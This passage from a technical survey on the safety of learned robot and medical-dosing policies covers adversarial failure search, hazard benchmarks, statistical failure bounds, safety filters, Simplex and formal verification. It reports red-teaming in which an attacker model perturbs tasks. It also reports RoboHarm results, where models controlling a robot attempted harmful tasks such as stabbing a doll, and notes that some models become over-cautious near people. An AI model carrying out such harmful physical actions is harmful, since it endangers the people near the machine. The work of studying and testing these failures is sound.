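Training on the task itself helps but doesn't make current models dependable. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven physical tasks, with four robots and 20 trials per task. All three had trained on demonstrations of those tasks, and their average success rates were 73.5%, 50.7% and 36.4%. Success rates can also differ widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) transcribes DeepMind's figures for the model of that name. In those figures, a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded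 in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

These rates measure task failure, not harm, but a policy that often fails at its task may not fail safely.

### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly produce ordinary situations, so developers also search for difficult ones. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an automated search that uses three models. An attacker model makes an ordinary task harder by rewording the instruction, editing the camera image or moving an obstacle during the attempt. The target model responds, and a third model judges whether the response is correct and safe. In one case, the attacker asked for salt and vinegar crisps that were not in the scene, and the target pointed to a jalapeño packet.

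Choromanski and colleagues used their video simulator to search for physical hazards. They generated scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot moves, so a filter that checks only the instruction would miss it. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers then rebuilt these scenes with props, and the physical robot behaved the same way. Searching in simulation first also protects equipment. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions an evaluation of a frontier model whose physical tests stopped after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

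This kind of search can't measure a failure rate, because the attacker picks difficult cases. If it finds 20 failures in 100 scenes, the rate in ordinary use could be far lower than 20%. Finding no failures may only mean that the attacker was weak.

### Whether robot models recognise danger

Robots that take spoken instructions need some understanding of everyday hazards, and several benchmarks now test it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of a Google DeepMind benchmark. They based many of its scenarios on injury reports from US emergency departments. It has three parts:

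- 319 written scenarios, with questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action
- 287 generated videos, 94 of which show a realistic injury
- 164 images, each with a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", where the model has to point to objects that it may handle

In the written scenarios, the three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse when the danger was visual or depended on the robot's own limits. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40% on videos, and models broke the stated rule in 38.6% to 75% of the image tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second to travel 1.1 metres.

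*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reported large gains for a model that plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to another model. By Utomo's transcription, it followed safety instructions in 97.9% of tests, up from 47.2% for its predecessor, and scored 93.0% on detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1%. DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The company still instructs users not to use Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, including healthcare (model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

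Answering questions about danger is also easier than acting safely. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures and warn that the results are not real-world failure rates.

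A separate test is whether a robot policy follows direct requests to do harm. In September 2026, the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled a physical two-armed robot. Each model faced five harmful tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or mixing bleach with ammonia, 20 times each. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* that GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 97% of trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. MolmoAct2 never refused but completed the harmful task in only 6% of trials.

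MolmoAct2's figure is low because the model lacks skill, and the figure would probably rise if the model improved. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated homes. A vision-language-action model with extra safety training never held back from a hazardous task. It caused harm in 10% to 38% of attempts, depending on the group of tests, and failed at the task in the rest. *LEASH* (2026) reports that some models have the opposite problem and become overly cautious when people are near a physical robot.

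### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a dangerous failure. If the true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot policy completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 50 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials if none fail, 470 if one fails, and 630 if two fail. The 3/n rule is less accurate for small samples, but the exact calculation shows that ten surgical robot operations without a failure would leave failure rates of up to 26% plausible.

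The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate per hour. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the upper bound on λ is 3/T. Three hundred one-minute trials without a failure total five hours, which gives a bound of 0.6 failures per hour. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot running day and night.

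### The rates that safety standards require

Industry uses one dangerous failure per million hours as a safety threshold. The machine safety standard ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions, such as an emergency stop, into five performance levels by their dangerous failure rate. Another standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) with similar thresholds, according to *What are performance levels?* by the sensor maker SICK.

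| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL | Clean hours needed to show a rate below the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | None | 30,000 (3.4 years) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 million (114 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 million (340 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 30 million (3,400 years) |

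The level needed depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. Texas Instruments (2022) says that the industrial robot standard then in use, ISO 10218-1, required level d or SIL 2, and a design where no single fault disables the safety function.

Manufacturers meet this requirement by calculating the rate from the failure rates of the parts, rather than by running a robot for 340 years. A channel (sensor, logic and switch) with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years fails about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, slightly too often for level d. Adding a second channel and automatic fault checks lowers the rate. The robot arm maker Universal Robots (2021) publishes a calculated rate for each of 15 safety functions, which the inspection company TÜV NORD has tested and certified.

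This calculation works because hardware parts wear out at random, at rates that engineers can measure on many identical parts. A neural network instead fails in situations that it handles badly, and every copy of it is likely to fail in the same ones. Its failure rate depends on how often those situations arise. There are no published figures for this, so engineers would have to estimate the failure rate entirely from testing.

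A fleet of a thousand robots running around the clock would reach 3 million hours in 125 days, but it would expose people to an unproven policy. Simulation could supply the hours safely, but it would measure the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that causes a failure every 100,000 hours, the real rate is at least ten times the limit for level d, no matter how many failure-free hours the simulator records.

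### What breaks the calculation

Even enough hours of testing would not be conclusive, because the 3/n rule applies only to independent trials of an unchanged system in the conditions of actual use.

Repeated trials may not be independent. If 300 trials consist of 10 scenes repeated 30 times, and the policy does the same thing each time, they carry the information of only 10 trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. In RoboHarm, for example, 20 of the 22 explicit refusals across 300 trials came from one model, Fable 5.1, refusing one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). Its 20% refusal rate is therefore a precise measure of its behaviour on the five tasks tested, but weak evidence of how often it would refuse other harmful requests.

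Software changes are another problem, since retraining can introduce failures that the old version didn't have. In the Toyota team's study, fine-tuning the general policy to turn a cup upside down made it much worse at that task in simulation. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. Strictly, the count of clean hours restarts after each such change unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect safety. Robot models change quickly. Google released the predecessor of Gemini Robotics ER 2 in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for the end of August. Collecting 3 million hours in that time would have required 800 to 1,000 robots running continuously.

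The robot's surroundings in use may also differ from those in the test. Suppose a robot never fails in good light but fails in 10% of attempts in dim light. A test in a bright laboratory could produce thousands of trials without a failure. In a warehouse that is dim a fifth of the time, the robot would fail in 2% of attempts.

Finally, testers must notice every failure. When the Toyota team had other people recheck about 27% of its physical trials, the reviewers disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of those trials. That much disagreement matters little when comparing success rates of 50% and 70%, but it is more than twice a 1% failure rate. A serious collision is easier to notice than a badly placed cup, though detecting a brief excess of force might require a sensor.

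Engineers usually base the safety claim on a separate protective function, simple enough that they can calculate its failure rate, rather than on the learned policy. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) points out that a rule such as stopping when a person comes within half a metre does not need a language model, because an ordinary monitor can enforce it.

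## Safety filters and fallback controllers during use

Engineers can protect people from a learned policy by placing a safety filter between the policy and the machine. The policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it on, adjusts it or replaces it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a filter can work regardless of how the policy chooses its actions. Developers can therefore retrain the policy without verifying the filter again, though they still need some confidence in the policy.

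The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a well-known filter that corrects a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed no information about the pilot because it responded to a flight path that led into the ground.

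A safety filter must act before harm becomes unavoidable, so it has to keep the system in states from which it can still reach safety. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but braking cannot prevent the crash. Shields, control barrier functions and the Simplex architecture meet this requirement in different ways.

### Shields

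A shield is a table of the actions permitted in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute it in advance from a written safety rule and a simplified model of what the surroundings can do:

1. List every state, including anything the rule needs to keep track of, such as how long a valve has been open.
2. Mark the states that break the rule.
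3. Mark any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state. Repeat until this adds no more states.
4. In each unmarked state, permit only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres while nobody was using water, the tank could be full three seconds later. The shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again. Within these limits, the policy can choose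 the most energy-efficient behaviour.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank. Many systems also behave partly at random, so no useful action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of each action and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. Small risks can still add up over many decisions: a policy that took an independent 0.001 risk of failure at each of 1,000 decisions would have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

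A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions, or check the policy's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. Replacement works with a finished policy, but a policy trained with it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues tested this on a simulated balancing pendulum in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). When a filter replaced unsafe actions during training and the algorithm learned only from the replacements, the resulting policies proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, so they would be dangerous if the filter failed. When the algorithm instead received a penalty for each unsafe proposal, the policies proposed no unsafe actions.

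A shield would be easy to compute and add to a sepsis policy with 25 possible doses, but deciding which actions it should forbid is harder. The shield could block every sudden jump in vasopressor dose that Jia and colleagues' retrained policy still recommended. But doctors occasionally made such jumps too, and some of their patients may have needed them.

### Control barrier functions

A robot arm can move at any speed in a continuous range, so a table of permitted actions would have to be coarse or enormous. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the system may approach danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In a common simple form, every action must satisfy:

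dh/dt ≥ −γh

The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. The rate constant γ sets how fast. If the policy's action breaks this condition, the filter picks the permitted action u closest to the proposed action u₀:

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Suppose a person stands 1.0 metre from a robot arm, and the arm must stay at least 0.4 metres away. At distance d the margin is h = d − 0.4. If the arm approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at the same speed, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes:

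v ≤ γ(d − 0.4)

With γ at 1 per second, a policy that always proposes an approach speed of 1.0 metre per second gets these results:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted approach speed | Effect on the proposed 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 1.0 m/s | None |
| 1.0 m | 0.6 m/s | Cut to 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m/s | Cut to 0.1 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0 | The arm stops |
| 0.3 m | −0.1 m/s | The arm backs away at 0.1 m/s |

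If the arm starts at 1.0 metre and always moves at the highest permitted speed, its margin after t seconds is 0.6e^(−t) metres. That is 22 centimetres after one second and 3 centimetres after three, and it never reaches zero. The last row matters because noise or modelling errors can push a real arm past the limit, and the same condition then requires the arm to move back.

A higher γ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With γ at 2 per second, the arm could keep its full speed until it was 0.9 metres away. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems with one such parameter to set how aggressively it intervenes. The filter's guarantee requires a known bound on disturbances and does not cover the faster, learned approximation that the paper also presents.

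The calculation for the arm assumes that the person stands still, the sensor measures the distance correctly, and the arm moves at exactly the speed the filter commands.

If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the gap initially closes at 2.2 metres per second and the 0.6-metre margin disappears in about 0.3 seconds. Stopping the arm would barely help, because the person alone covers 0.6 metres in under 0.4 seconds. A filter that allows for the person's speed subtracts it from the permitted speed of 0.6 metres per second, which gives −1.0, so the arm would have to retreat at 1.0 metre per second. If it cannot, no filter can maintain the minimum distance, but a filter can still ensure that the arm has stopped by the time the person reaches it.

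A sensor error has a similar effect. If the sensor reports distances 0.2 metres too long, a person at 0.5 metres appears to be at 0.7, and the filter permits 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.1. The arm could eventually come within 0.2 metres of the person. Engineers can add the sensor's largest error to the minimum distance, but this doesn't help if the sensor fails to detect the person.

A heavy arm also cannot change speed instantly. If it brakes at only 0.2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.9 metres to stop from 0.6 metres per second, so it would end up 0.1 metres from the person. The permitted speed then has to reflect the braking distance:

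v ≤ √(2b(d − 0.4))

Here b is the deceleration, and the formula gives 0.49 metres per second at a distance of 1.0 metre. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for a vehicle approaching a wall.

A safety filter can stop a robot from finishing its task. If a robot arm must stay at least 0.4 metres from a person and its goal lies directly behind them, the policy keeps commanding forward movement, the filter keeps cancelling it, and the arm stays at 0.4 metres indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

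### The Simplex arrangement

In the Simplex arrangement, a monitor switches control from the policy to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified to be safe. On a wheeled robot, for example, the fallback controller may do little more than brake.

In Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, the monitor checks whether the policy's next action would leave the rover too close to an obstacle to stop. The rover travels at up to 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so its longest braking distance is 0.8² / (2 × 1.6), or 0.2 metres. The designers added a 0.2-metre safety distance and another 0.01 metres for blind spots between sensors. At full speed, the fallback controller therefore takes over if the next action would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle.

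Control returns to the policy only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five decisions at full speed, and it prevents rapid switching between controllers. Early Simplex designs never returned control automatically, and some systems still wait for a person to check the problem first. Waiting is safer if the cause is unknown, but it interrupts the work for longer.

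The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues used these episodes to retrain the policy while the fallback was in control. In a separate test without the fallback, the retrained policy proposed an unsafe action in 0.8% of runs, down from 10% before retraining, and reached the goal in 97%, up from 86.5%.

According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the main difficulty in Simplex designs is deciding when to switch to the fallback controller. If the monitor switches too late, the fallback can no longer prevent the harm, and if it switches too early, the learned policy is rarely used. Verifying the fallback can also be difficult when simple braking isn't enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback controller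 with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a practical complement to testing where complete verification of a learned system is infeasible.

### Protective functions in industrial robots

Industrial robots already have protective functions that work whether a person or a learning algorithm wrote the program. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-1:2025, covers several of them:

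- An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot.
- A protective stop halts it when a safety device detects a hazard, such as someone entering its workspace.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person approaches, so that it can stop before contact.
- Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike.

Speed and separation monitoring resembles the barrier function, except that engineers also have to account for the person's movement and the robot's delay in stopping. The 2025 edition incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share space with people, and adds a maximum-force test for one of its two classes of robot. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can qualify as collaborative. Safety depends on more than the arm. For example, a force that is harmless through a padded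 gripper could cause a serious wound through a screwdriver.

### Why cutting power does not make a humanoid safe

Most industrial machines become safe when they lose power, because they coast or brake to a standstill and stay there without electricity or software. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To stand still safely, it needs working motors, sensors and a balancing policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "fail-passive gap".

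The Siemens team had a Unitree G1 humanoid move small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless command and the robot comes to a balanced standstill. Established methods can assess everything up to the point where the controller sends the command. In a comparable ordinary machine, the last step is a pair of switches that cut the power, with a calculated dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody has established a comparable failure rate for the humanoid's balancing policy.

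Stopping too sharply can itself make the robot fall. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to complete the step first. Stopping took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total, including detection and communication, at about 1.1 seconds. This affects how far the light curtain must be from the robot. The standard formula is:

S = KT + C

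K is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is about 0.13 metres, so the distance is 1.6 × 1.1 + 0.13, or 1.9 metres. This is longer than the shorter side of the workspace, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain. If the robot could always stop in 0.3 seconds, about 0.8 metres would be enough.

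The team interrupted the wireless link 12 times in four ways, and the robot reached a stable standstill every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

Another approach is to keep the robot out of states from which it cannot stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated stops to recognise such states and trigger the fallback controller before the robot enters them. In simulation, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states on a cautious setting but also flagged 38% of safe ones. On a more balanced setting, it classified about 94% of each correctly. On data from the physical robot, it recognised 94% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones.

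Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies safety integrity level 2. This seems mistaken for a monitor in constant use. If the robot approached one unsafe state an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, there would be 0.006 dangerous failures an hour, 6,000 times the upper limit for that level. Standards allow figures like 99% only for functions that are rarely needed. Five months later, three of the paper's seven authors concluded in the Siemens study that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. ISO's standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a draft.

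### Closed-loop insulin delivery

Machines adjust insulin doses for many people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Most systems are hybrids that still require the user to announce meals.

Automated insulin delivery systems commonly include simple protections around the main algorithm. A cap limits how much insulin the algorithm can give. If a faulty sensor reading leads it to propose 4 units an hour and the cap is 2, the pump delivers only 2, although the cap also slows treatment when glucose really is high. The pump suspends insulin when glucose is low or falling towards a low level. If the sensor signal is lost, the system returns to a fixed rate set in advance for that patient, which is a familiar treatment but does not guarantee safety.

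An insulin pump has to suspend delivery before glucose is low. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, explain that rapid-acting insulin begins to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. The sensor also lags behind the glucose level in the blood. If glucose is 100 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 2 a minute, it will reach 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 15 minutes. Switching off the pump at 70 is too late, because insulin delivered over the past hour or more is still acting.

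Phan and colleagues applied the Simplex arrangement to this problem in simulation, with zero insulin as the fallback. The monitor used a model of the patient to predict whether glucose would stay above 4 millimoles per litre (about 72 milligrams per decilitre) if the pump stopped. Stopping the pump cannot reverse an overdose, so a patient may still be in danger after the switch, unlike a rover that has braked to a halt. Safety therefore depends on the prediction, and if a real patient were more sensitive to insulin than the model assumed, the monitor could switch too late.

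The clinical evidence for closed-loop delivery is strong. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe an analysis of 28 randomised trials in which all the hybrid systems reduced the time patients spent with low glucose. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* analyses up to 48 months of closed-loop use by patients who were 10 to 16 years old at diagnosis.

Most of this evidence, however, concerns conventional algorithms rather than learned policies. Some of these algorithms respond to the current glucose level and its recent history. Others use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and chooses the dose that should keep it near the target. In one randomised crossover study, a personalised version of model predictive control kept glucose in the target range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for an algorithm that responded to current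 and recent glucose. Time spent at low glucose levels did not differ significantly.

The review's best trial evidence for a learned controller comes from a small crossover study of a neural network. The network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established model predictive controller, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was also almost the same, at 1.9% and 1.8%, but the network needed only a sixth of the computation.

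Insulin controllers based on reinforcement learning are further from clinical use. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of systems that do not need meal announcements, includes one that researchers evaluated on virtual patients. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) write in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that problems with safety and training efficiency have held back clinical use. Their controller guides the policy away from unsafe doses and corrects any it still proposes. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control and a separate limiter. The success of insulin pumps therefore supports automatic dosing with built-in protections, but it provides little evidence about whether those protections would be enough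 for a policy that learned by trial and error.

The standard IEC 60601-1-10 sets requirements for developing controllers that automatically regulate a patient's physiology. The main US guidance is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which is not legally binding. Besides insulin pumps, it covers ventilators, anaesthesia machines and systems that adjust fluids or blood pressure drugs in response to measured blood pressure. A sepsis policy that controlled the pumps itself could therefore fall within its scope, but one that only advised a doctor would not be a closed-loop device. The guidance warns that automation can introduce hazards such as flawed algorithms, behaviour that staff cannot follow, and automation bias. It gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss learned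 algorithms with the FDA individually.

### Over-caution and hazards that a filter cannot sense

People may switch off a filter that intervenes too often. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should intervene only within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery would become impossible. One pilot said a single false intervention would probably make pilots turn the system off. People are more tolerant of lift doors that reopen for no reason, because the interruption barely inconveniences them. The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards therefore depends on the task as well as the severity of the harm.

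Filters also protect only against hazards that they can measure. A filter that monitors the distance to people would not stop a robot from closing a laptop on a pair of scissors, which a robot did in tests by Choromanski and colleagues. An insulin controller that counts only carbohydrates cannot predict the delayed rise in glucose after a meal high in fat or protein. If the policy and the filter use the same faulty sensor, both can be wrong at once.

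Faulty information can make the protective action itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that makes Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This works because a conscious pilot can normally take over. A sepsis policy could likewise stop giving advice when its data look unreliable, but only if the doctor is ready to decide without it.

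## Formal verification of learned policies

Formal verification is done before a policy is used, whereas a safety filter checks each action during use. Engineers write down a property that the policy should have and try to prove that it holds in every case that a model of the world allows. Unlike testing, a proof also covers cases that nobody thought to try. But it covers them only as the model describes them, so its value for safety depends on how well the model matches the world.

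### Probabilistic model checking

If a model has a limited number of states, a program called a model checker can calculate the exact probability of an outcome. The numbers in the following example come from *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), but the names of the states and treatments are illustrative.

| State | Treatment | What happens next |
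|---|---|---|
| Admitted | A | Organ failure (0.7) or survival (0.3) |
| Admitted | B | Organ failure (0.4) or death (0.6) |
| Organ failure | A | Survival (0.8) or death (0.2) |

1. Fix the policy, for example "always give treatment A". With no choices left, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next.
2. Build the chain by starting at admission and following every transition that the policy makes possible. States that the policy never reaches drop out.
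3. State the property in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time. P=?(◇ survival) asks for the probability that the patient eventually survives.
4. Calculate backwards from the outcomes. A patient with organ failure survives with probability 0.8, so a newly admitted patient survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.86.

Giving treatment B at admission leads to survival with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The model has no other policies, so the best achievable survival probability is 0.86 and the worst is 0.32. The same notation can express more detailed questions, such as the probability of surviving without ever having organ failure, which is 0.3 under treatment A and zero under treatment B.

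Model checking also handles illnesses of unlimited length. Suppose that at each step half of the patients with organ failure stay in that state, 40% survive and 10% die. Their survival probability x satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.5x, so x is again 0.8. A simulation would have to stop eventually, but the equation covers every possible length of stay. Larger models have one such equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together.

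Properties can include a time limit. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a learned policy for ordering blood platelets, which last only about five days. The policy had a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of filling the store, which could lead to waste. This problem is well suited to modeling because stock levels follow from simple arithmetic, although demand still has to be estimated.

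### The sepsis benchmark

The tool COOL-MC combines reinforcement learning with the model checker Storm. In February 2026, Gross applied it to ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that Choudhary and colleagues built from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 25 actions and 717 states, including an added starting state that reproduces the mix of patients at admission. It is small enough to calculate the best and worst results that any policy could achieve, as well as the results of one trained policy.

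| Result in the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 0.8751 |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 0.633 |
| Severe organ dysfunction at some point, under the policy that best avoids it | 0.4428 |
| Survival under the trained policy | 0.8751 |
| Survival under the trained policy without ever receiving either treatment | 0.2159 |
| Maximum fluids and maximum vasopressor together at some point, under the trained policy | 0.1029 |

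These figures have no sampling error once the model is fixed, unlike statistical estimates of a policy's value. They also describe how the policy treats patients, which a single survival figure does not. However, some labels are rough, such as "severe organ dysfunction", which means a score in the top quarter and not one above a clinical threshold.

The trained policy achieved the best possible survival, which its training made likely. Gross first trained a neural network to copy the optimal policy that the model checker calculated. During 25,000 further training episodes, a shield replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The result shows that the tool can verify a neural network policy, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can discover good treatment.

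The worst-case figure of 0.633 also understates the harm that the worst real treatment would do. The model replaces rarely given doses with common ones, so all 25 actions have identical effects in a state with only one common dose. A policy could recommend the maximum dose of both drugs in such a state, against all medical practice, without changing the calculated survival.

### Why the optimal policy can still worry a clinician

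Gross also examined which of the 47 measurements most influenced the policy's choices. One method was to shuffle the values of a single measurement between states and record how much the choices changed. By this method, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Removing that input from the network also reduced survival more than removing any other.

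This does not affect the formal result, because the survival probability depends only on which action the policy takes in each state, not why. Every patient in a state has the same 47 values, the group's averages, so a given fluid history always comes with the same blood pressure and organ function. A policy can therefore choose correctly by recognising the fluid history alone.

Real patients vary more than those in the model. Two people may both have received a litre of fluid, but one may still need more while the other has fluid building up in the lungs. If the policy mostly continues or adjusts the previous dose, it may treat them alike. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to do this, which could fail outside the model.

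The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Previous treatment is useful information, and Jia and colleagues gave their policy the previous vasopressor dose to prevent sudden changes. An input can also rank first without the policy ignoring the others. A more direct test would give the policy realistic patients with the same fluid history but different conditions and see whether its recommendations differ.

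### Limits of the sepsis model

The model assigns the same transition probabilities to every patient in a state, although its 716 original states group patients who are only similar. Using more states would separate patients better but leave fewer records for estimating each transition.

Those estimates can change the result substantially. Choudhary and colleagues built a second version of the model that required a treatment to have been seen at least 6 times in a state, instead of at least 21. The best achievable survival rate rose from 88% to 96%, although only 77% of the patients in the data survived. The researchers suspect that the optimal policy relied on rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. If all six patients who received a treatment improved, the model assigns the treatment a 100% chance of improvement, but the data are compatible with a true chance as low as 61%.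 A model checker would still calculate the 88% and 96% figures correctly for their respective models.

The records also describe care between 2001 and 2012, and treatment has changed since. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) assembles records of 35,239 intensive-care patients from a more recent version of the same hospital database. Rebuilding the model with newer records would make it more current, but would not fix the problems caused by grouping patients or by doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment.

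COOL-MC also handles only policies without memory, which choose an action from the present state alone. This matters because Choudhary and colleagues warn that an optimal policy in their model may change the vasopressor dose suddenly. Adding the previous dose to the state would help, but with five dose levels this could increase the number of states from 716 to 3,580. None of the properties that Gross reports for the sepsis policy measures sudden dose changes, so the policy could have the hazard that Jia and colleagues found and still reach 0.8751.

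### Bounding what a neural network can do

A robot arm's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers cannot list all its states. Neural network verification instead calculates limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in a given range.

Suppose a very small network sets an arm's approach speed v from its distance d to a person, in metres:

v = max(0, d − 0.4) − max(0, d − 1.0)

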